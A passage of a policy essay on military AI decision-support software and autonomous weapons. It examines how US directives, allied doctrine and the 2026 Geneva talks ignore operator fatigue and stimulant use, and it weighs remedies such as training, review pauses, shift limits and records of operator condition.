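The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that officials have neglected such software because they assume it preserves human judgement. In their view, the software narrows the decision before a person sees it.

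Their reading fits the directive's text, except where the software is part of a weapon, and the officer's program is not. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, has published a similar complaint that the directive lacks the scope and depth needed for current military AI.

The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive reprints, require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" when they use AI. This duty is not limited to weapons, so it also applies to decision-support software. But the principles do not include the operator certificates, interface standards and tests that the directive requires for weapons.

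Extending the whole directive to decision aids would be a mistake. Engineers may update such software every few weeks, and senior officials could not approve each version. They might also have to review programs that mainly help staff plan fuel deliveries. Applying only the rules on training, controls and testing to software that recommends targets would close most of the gap with much less work.

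### What changed in 2026

American policy in 2026 has mainly tried to speed up the use of AI. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association took this to imply that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

In a June memorandum, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to what operators must do.

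The memorandum also orders a training curriculum on what AI can do and where it fails. The White House wants systems to be "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor them and take corrective action when needed. A person can do that only while alert, but the memorandum does not mention sleep, fatigue or medication.

Congress has also concentrated on the machine. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would set requirements for human judgement over autonomous weapons. A Senate committee put much of it into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, that draft requires ways to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control and records of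 how a system selected its targets. It would also make the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. The association's summary includes nothing on how long operators may work or what drugs they may take.

A new Autonomous Warfare Command could fill the gap. Hegseth announced it in September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of October 2027 for the command to begin operating and a deadline of 4 December for directing the services on robotics career fields. Whoever defines those careers could include rest and medical standards, much as air forces did for pilots. Vincent's account of the milestones mentions no such plan.

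### British, French and NATO documents

America's allies use similarly broad language about AI. The Cove quotes three formulas:

- British defence rules from November 2024 call for "appropriate human oversight".
- A wider British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".
- NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

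A lawyer could argue that "context" includes an operator having been awake for 20 hours, or that "care" rules out using her in that state. But none of the three phrases settles either question or gives a commander anything to measure.

France has come closer to addressing how enhancement affects the use of force. In December 2020 the defence ministry's ethics committee accepted research on augmented soldiers but opposed changes that would affect a soldier's free will or control over force. This would count against a device that nudged an officer towards approving targets. It is harder to apply to modafinil, which might improve the officer's alertness while distorting her confidence. The committee's opinion is advisory and does not specify which drugs doctors should prescribe.

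The United States has no equivalent national doctrine. Davis and colleagues found no unified strategy, command authority or operational framework for moving human augmentation from the laboratory to the field. They want the White House to coordinate the work, allies to agree on limits such as a ban on enhancement without consent, and designers to make enhancements reversible. Their recommendations mostly concern competition with China and Russia, and none addresses how an enhanced person checks a machine's advice.

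### The gap between the two sets of rules

The table compares what the main documents cover.

| Rules | Who or what they cover | Fatigue or stimulants | Decision aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's modafinil rules | Aircrew | Detailed rules | Not mentioned |
| US Air Force practice described by Woodring | Aircrew | Stimulants, with a flight surgeon's advice | Not mentioned |
| Directive 3000.09, sections on policy and responsibilities | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Not mentioned | Excluded unless part of a weapon |
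| White House memorandum of June 2026 | AI across national security | Not mentioned | Covered as AI, with no specific rule for operators |
| Senate committee draft, as summarised by the Arms Control Association | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Not mentioned | Possibly covered |

The AI rules here do not mention operator fatigue or medication, and the stimulant rules do not mention decision aids. An unpublished order or local procedure might connect the two, but these documents contain no instruction on whether someone who has been awake for 20 hours and has taken modafinil may approve an AI-recommended strike.

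Critics of the AI rules also overlook sleep. Rosen and Anderson-Samways discuss automation bias, confirmation bias and the loss of skills, but not sleep. This is probably because sleep researchers and flight surgeons publish in medical journals, which few people who draft weapons policy have reason to read.

### Training against automation bias

Armed forces already accept training as the remedy. The evidence is strongest for training that lets people experience the machine's mistakes; warnings alone helped much less. A commander could introduce such training without new legislation.

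Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, want military academies to teach commanders to write down the reasoning behind their decisions and to have colleagues argue against the machine's answer. Both habits could help a staff that has a day to plan a strike. They may be harder to use for an officer who has two minutes to decide at 3 a.m. and may have no colleague free to argue with her.

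Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80% of automated recommendations even when these were wrong, compared with 8% for West Point cadets and 43% for engineering students meeting an aid's first mistake. The rate depends so heavily on the people and the task that no single figure can show how much training a targeting cell needs.

The military objection is that training people to doubt machines could teach them to doubt correct warnings. An air-defence crew that hesitates over a real missile may die. Instructors can reduce this danger by scoring both kinds of error, so that trainees fail if they either accept everything or reject everything. They should also run some of the exercises at the end of a night shift. The Berlin students learned while rested and could still apply their training after a night awake, but their workload was light.

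### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

ARI bases the number partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand the traffic around an automated car. By its account, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and they gain little after about seven. However, the study is a weak guide to targeting, where an officer has to work out whether the software has identified a building correctly, rather than notice where other cars are.

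The proposal is also hard to reconcile with ARI's own account of the Patriot. In one of the 2003 shootdowns, that of a British Tornado, the operator had less than ten seconds. ARI argues that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it in ten seconds or less. If so, five seconds is too short for the judgement the rule is meant to protect.

A compulsory pause could also fail if the operator does not understand what the next step will do, as a similar safeguard did in the second Patriot shootdown. After the Tornado shootdown, the Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before firing. A tactical director then ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without knowing or remembering that this would make the system fire automatically.

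The best argument for the proposal is that a minimum pause would make human approval the norm, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify the exception. This argument depends little on the pause's exact length. ARI presents the pause as necessary for judgement but does not claim that it guarantees it.

Military planners have two serious objections to the rule. The first is speed, since a missile travelling at a kilometre a second covers five kilometres during the pause. ARI's exemption for defensive systems deals with most of these cases. The second is communications. An enemy can make human approval impossible by jamming the link between a drone and its operator, and War on the Rocks notes that US forces are preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Commanders there might routinely waive the rule, which would then apply mainly where the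 link was good and a person could easily have approved the strike.

The rule would not help the officer, because it covers autonomous engagements and she already has two minutes. Congress could extend it to decision aids, but a five-second minimum would be almost useless. For the 20 people in the earlier example, who have 3,000 reviews to do in a 12-hour shift, it would take up only about 4 of their 240 working hours. A five-minute minimum would take 250 hours, which is more than they have. A minimum long enough to matter would therefore also limit how many targets a cell can handle. Even then, an operator could wait for the timer to run out without opening the old imagery.

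### Limits on shifts and recommendations

Armed forces could limit the workload directly, as they do for aircrew. A commander would choose a shift length and a minimum review time, and work out how many recommendations the cell may handle. Twenty people on an eight-hour shift have 9,600 minutes between them, so if three people each spend five minutes on every recommendation, the cell can review at most 640. If the software produces 1,000, the commander can leave 360 for the next shift or find 12 more people. This calculation leaves no time for breaks or briefings, so the real limit should be lower.

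Rosen and Anderson-Samways would in effect impose a limit of this kind, though they do not present it as a cap. They want a human to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. If there are six stages and each review takes five minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, more than twice the 240 hours that the cell of 20 has in a 12-hour shift. A commander who followed the rule would have to add staff or accept fewer targets.

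Commanders would object that the enemy keeps fighting after a shift ends. A mobile launcher may move before the next reviewer arrives, and refusing to exceed the limit could get soldiers under fire killed. They might add that doing more with fewer people was the main reason for buying the software.

The first objection justifies exceptions, such as for a unit under attack, but not unlimited hours for everyone. Planners choose many targets days or weeks ahead, which leaves time for a rested reviewer to check them. The second objection is about money. A cell of 32 is far smaller than the 2,000 people who once did similar work, so an armed force could pay for proper shifts and keep most of the saving.

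Unlike the other remedies, limits would not depend on tired people noticing that they are tired, which the experiments suggest people do badly.

### Records of the operator's condition

If the Senate draft becomes law, investigators should be able to see which data and logic a system used to select the target of a mistaken strike. The draft would also create a collection of reports on failures and near misses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want similar records for decision aids, including the software's reasoning in a form people can read.

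None of these proposals would record that the reviewer had been awake for 20 hours. A useful entry could be short, listing when she last slept, when her shift began, any stimulant and dose, and how many recommendations she had reviewed that day. The stimulant may already be in her medical file and the shift on a roster, but somebody would have to link these to the record of the strike before investigators could look for a pattern.

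After a few hundred mistakes and near misses, analysts could check whether errors cluster late in shifts or after a particular drug. They would need the same details for decisions that went well, since a drug that most reviewers take will precede most mistakes even if it doesn't cause them.

Operators have good reason to dislike having their sleep and medical history logged. Major Schmidt lost his flying career after Tarnak Farms, and an officer who expects a prosecutor to read the log may falsely write that she slept for eight hours. A commander may also worry that an enemy who stole the records would learn when the headquarters was at its weakest. Some soldiers will fairly object to their superiors reading their medical history.

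An armed force could meet most of these concerns by giving the details only to a safety team, removing names before analysis and excluding the details from disciplinary cases. But that exclusion could also protect a commander who ordered an exhausted officer to approve strikes, because the log might be the best evidence against the commander. The force could reasonably keep the officer's drug and sleep records confidential while leaving the roster, which the commander wrote, open to investigators.

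## What arms-control talks say about operators

A log of the officer's sleep and shifts would help her own armed force but would not bind others. States work on common rules mainly in Geneva, where a group of governmental experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a text.

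### The draft text

The group's task from 2024 to 2026 was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". States left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as delegations commented.

Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a debate that September over the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 reports the definition Pakistan offered in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Under this definition, human judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether forces have taken feasible precautions. Human control means the power to act on those decisions by starting or stopping an attack or changing its target.

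Pakistan's distinction between control and judgement is useful for thinking about tired operators. A tired officer at 3 a.m. has control because she can still reject a target with one click. But lack of sleep mainly threatens her judgement, and being able to reject a target helps little if she doesn't notice a reason to do so.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has several clauses that could apply to an operator's condition.

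| Subject | Wording | How it could cover a tired or drugged operator |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | "Context" could include 20 hours awake |
| Training | "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" | Courses could teach the effects of sleep loss |
| Testing | "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments" | Tests could include a crew at the end of a night shift |
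| Automation bias | "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" | States could study whether fatigue or drugs make it worse |

These readings are possible, but the draft does not mention fatigue, sleep or medication. Its examples of human control mostly concern aspects of the weapon, such as its types of target, the area it covers and how long it operates. One example, a limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself, might have protected operators' attention, since a supervisor can watch only a limited number at once.

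The clause on automation bias specifies no method or target. A state could claim to comply by warning its operators, although warnings alone have worked poorly in experiments.

### What the group adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after cutting much of the June draft. According to 한겨레21, the cuts included a limit on the number of engagements and a ban on using weapons whose effects forces cannot anticipate and limit. States also dropped a clause saying they should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon works. Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative offered definitions the next day, but none of the four terms is in the final report.

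The loss of traceability makes it harder to assess operators as well as machines. After a mistaken strike, investigators need to know what the software showed the operator before they can judge whether she should have noticed an error.

In a session on 3 September, the chair explained one of the other cuts (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). A paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons had used "shall", which some delegations rejected as treaty language. Changing it to "should" risked weakening duties that states already had, so he removed the paragraph. Anyone who proposes a new duty on operators' rest would face a similar choice, although "should" would do less harm where no clear duty exists yet.

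Delegations also argued over word order. The June draft referred to "human judgement and control", and the alternative was "control and human judgement". Under the alternative, a state could argue that a machine may supply the control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both nouns. On the last day, in a statement recorded by the United Nations, Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text and said that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

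Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### Whether the text covers decision aids

The adopted text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the new wording is looser. It could cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it might feed data to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to include that program in a weapons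 review. He adds that it is unclear whether states intended this.

The officer's software only advises her, so the description doesn't cover it as long as it is separate from any such weapon. If her unit connected it to one, the combination might be covered even with her approval. The chair told delegates that coverage depends on what a system can do, so a system that could fire without her approval would probably be covered even if the unit always asked her first.

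### The November review conference

States took the report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

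The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue one elsewhere.

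The delay matters less to operators than the content. Even the fuller June draft would not have given the officer a right to rest, though the new talks could still add one if a state proposed it.

### What each side assumes about the operator

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the technology.

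| Position | What it asks for | What it seems to assume about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| States seeking a treaty | Binding limits on weapons, with human judgement and control | Can judge and intervene if the rules restrict what the weapon does |
| United States | Existing law and a flexible standard | Will use judgement suited to the circumstances, given training and a good design |
| Russia | Existing law, balanced against defence needs | Needs no protection beyond the present rules |
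| Türkiye | A non-binding framework | Can do much of the judging before the weapon is launched |
| Red Cross | Binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" | Can supervise the weapon and step in when necessary |

Supporters of a treaty have paid more attention to how operators fail. Stop Killer Robots told the group in March 2026 that automation bias threatens meaningful human control. But one of the safeguards Human Rights Watch wanted to keep, the ability to deactivate a weapon, works only if someone is alert enough to see that the weapon has gone wrong. Limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate are more robust, because they still work if the supervisor falls asleep.

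In March 2026 the US delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). This wording has a different weakness, because an exhausted officer who misreads an image and approves a strike on a school can still have acted in good faith. "Care" is more demanding, and might require her commander to replace her with a rested officer.

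The United States argues that no fixed standard could suit every weapon. A system that shoots down drones may leave its operator seconds to decide, while a munition circling over a city may leave much longer. This is a good argument against one minimum review time for all weapons, but a weaker one against rules on rest, since both operators need sleep. In their article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani accept that flexible judgement may work well in short engagements. They doubt that it works in long campaigns with huge target lists, and suggest minimum review procedures. Their evidence includes disputed reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza.

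States that prefer existing law could also argue that it already covers fatigue. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. A commander who leaves this check to someone who has been awake for 20 hours, when a rested reviewer is available, arguably breaches that duty. This reading is plausible, and would make existing law stricter than many commanders may realise. However, if nobody else was on shift, a commander could easily argue that a better check wasn't feasible, even if the commander was responsible for the roster.

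### Agreements that reach beyond weapons

The officer is better covered by the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary text that the United States launched in 2023. It applies to military AI generally, including decision aids. Endorsing states say they should train personnel who use AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration.

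The Declaration treats automation bias as something training can reduce. The experiments support this up to a point, but a course cannot ensure that an officer who has gone a night without sleep will apply what she learned. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes the related objection that putting a human in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risks.

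The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, also cover more than weapons. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in 2026. The summits produce voluntary statements about human responsibility, training and testing. China did not endorse the 2024 statement, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the 2026 one.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, and informal exchanges followed in Geneva in 2026. States can therefore discuss decision aids without first deciding whether they are weapons. Such resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can pass them by majority vote, so a single state cannot block wording on, for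 example, operators' rest.

### UNIDIR's options for neurotechnology

The talks on autonomous weapons have barely discussed devices that read or stimulate the brain. In a 2025 primer for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Mantellassi and Madziwa consider where such devices might fit into arms control and rank the possibilities by urgency.

Export controls come first, because companies already sell some of the technology. Governments would have to specify which devices or components to control, and avoid blocking medical ones. This will be difficult because the electrodes that help a paralysed patient move a cursor might also help a pilot direct drones, and a headband that monitors drowsiness is useful to both lorry drivers and targeting officers. Export controls would also affect only who can buy a device, so they would not limit what an armed force does with devices it makes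 itself, or protect a soldier who does not want to wear one.

They also warn that connected devices could become targets for espionage or sabotage. They found no work on how this risk relates to international talks on cybersecurity.

The expert group on autonomous weapons is a more natural place to discuss operators. Mantellassi and Madziwa point out that a brain link could change what counts as enough human control and make it harder to say who is responsible. The group could, for example, ask whether a person who fires through a brain signal has a real chance to stop. It could start from Koecke's case against interfaces that fire before the soldier is aware of a target. But the group has struggled to agree on the word "human", and some states would probably see brain interfaces as another reason for delay.

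The conventions on biological and chemical weapons might cover agents that attack people's thinking. They don't fit enhancement well, because an armed force that gives its own officer modafinil to keep her awake is using it as a medicine, not a weapon. Mantellassi and Madziwa think a new agreement on neurotechnology may become necessary in the long term but is premature now. That seems right while armed forces barely use the devices and there is only weak evidence that the devices help operators.

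Few governments have responded. Switzerland organised a Security Council briefing in 2024 where neurotechnology came up briefly. The US Commerce Department has asked industry about export controls on brain-computer interfaces, and the European Union has worked on controls of its own. Britain submitted papers on neuroscience to meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2012 and 2016. Most other international work, at UNESCO and the Human Rights Council, concerns ethics and human rights more than war.

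### Whether operator condition could be a treaty duty

A treaty could require that operators be fit to exercise judgement. The rule would be easy to write, but states would disagree about what it meant, because no test of such fitness exists. The alternatives measure something narrower than fitness to exercise judgement.

| Duty | Evidence of compliance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hours on duty | Rosters | Does not show how long someone has been awake |
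| Require a vigilance test each shift | Scores | Measures reaction speed and not judgement |
| Restrict stimulants | Prescriptions, or blood and urine tests | Intrudes on medical privacy and may leave people sleepier |
| Train operators | Course outlines and certificates | Shows what someone learned months ago |
| Review each weapon's legality | A legal review before use | Other states rarely see it |

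A limit on duty hours looks the most workable. It needs no medical data and resembles the rules that many countries apply to lorry drivers. In the European Union, a device in the cab records driving time and inspectors can check it at the roadside. Military headquarters have no equivalent of roadside checks, however, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectors.

Suppose states did agree to let inspectors examine a random sample of shift records. If a share v of the records shows a breach, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is:

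chance of detection = 1 − (1 − v)^n

If 5% of shifts break the limit and the records are accurate, a sample of 60 records has about a 95% chance of including a breach. If the unit falsifies nine in ten of the bad records, only 0.5% of records show a breach and the chance falls to 26%. Inspectors would then need to sample about 600 records to restore the 95% chance. Accurate records therefore matter more than a large inspectorate, but the people who keep them have a reason to falsify them.

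Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than fraud. A targeting cell's rosters show how many people review strikes and at what hour the fewest are on duty. States are unlikely to give these rosters to treaty partners they may one day fight. Even on weapons reviews, the December draft only encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data.

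Medical privacy rules out much of the rest. To enforce a limit on stimulants, someone would have to test soldiers or read their prescriptions, and caffeine would be almost impossible to police. Brain monitors would measure alertness more directly, but Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that the data could expose soldiers to surveillance and discrimination. States could publish anonymous statistics, such as the share of shifts longer than 12 hours, but in a cell of 20 people, colleagues could often guess which people a figure referred to.

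States already accept duties that outsiders cannot verify, so these problems do not by themselves rule out the idea. A state party to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons, yet no international body checks the reviews. Military lawyers can still cite the duty when they insist on a review, and investigators can ask for the review after a disaster. A duty on rest could work the same way. But a weapons review can stay valid until the weapon or its use changes, while an operator's condition changes every night, so a commander has many more chances to ignore the rule.

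Adding the operator's condition to duties that states have already discussed would be simpler. As with the American directive, negotiators could specify that testing includes tired crews and add sleep loss and stimulants to the training clause. The December draft also requires states to have internal ways to investigate incidents that may violate the law of war, and those investigations could record how long the operator had been awake. Each addition would take one sentence and would not require a state to show its rosters to a rival.

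A commander under attack would still need exceptions, and a state could comply on paper while its cells worked double shifts. The additions also wouldn't cover the officer unless the instrument applied to decision aids. The Political Declaration already applies to them, so its supporters could add a sentence about rest without waiting for Russia's agreement. That sentence wouldn't be binding, but the officer could cite it when she asked for relief.
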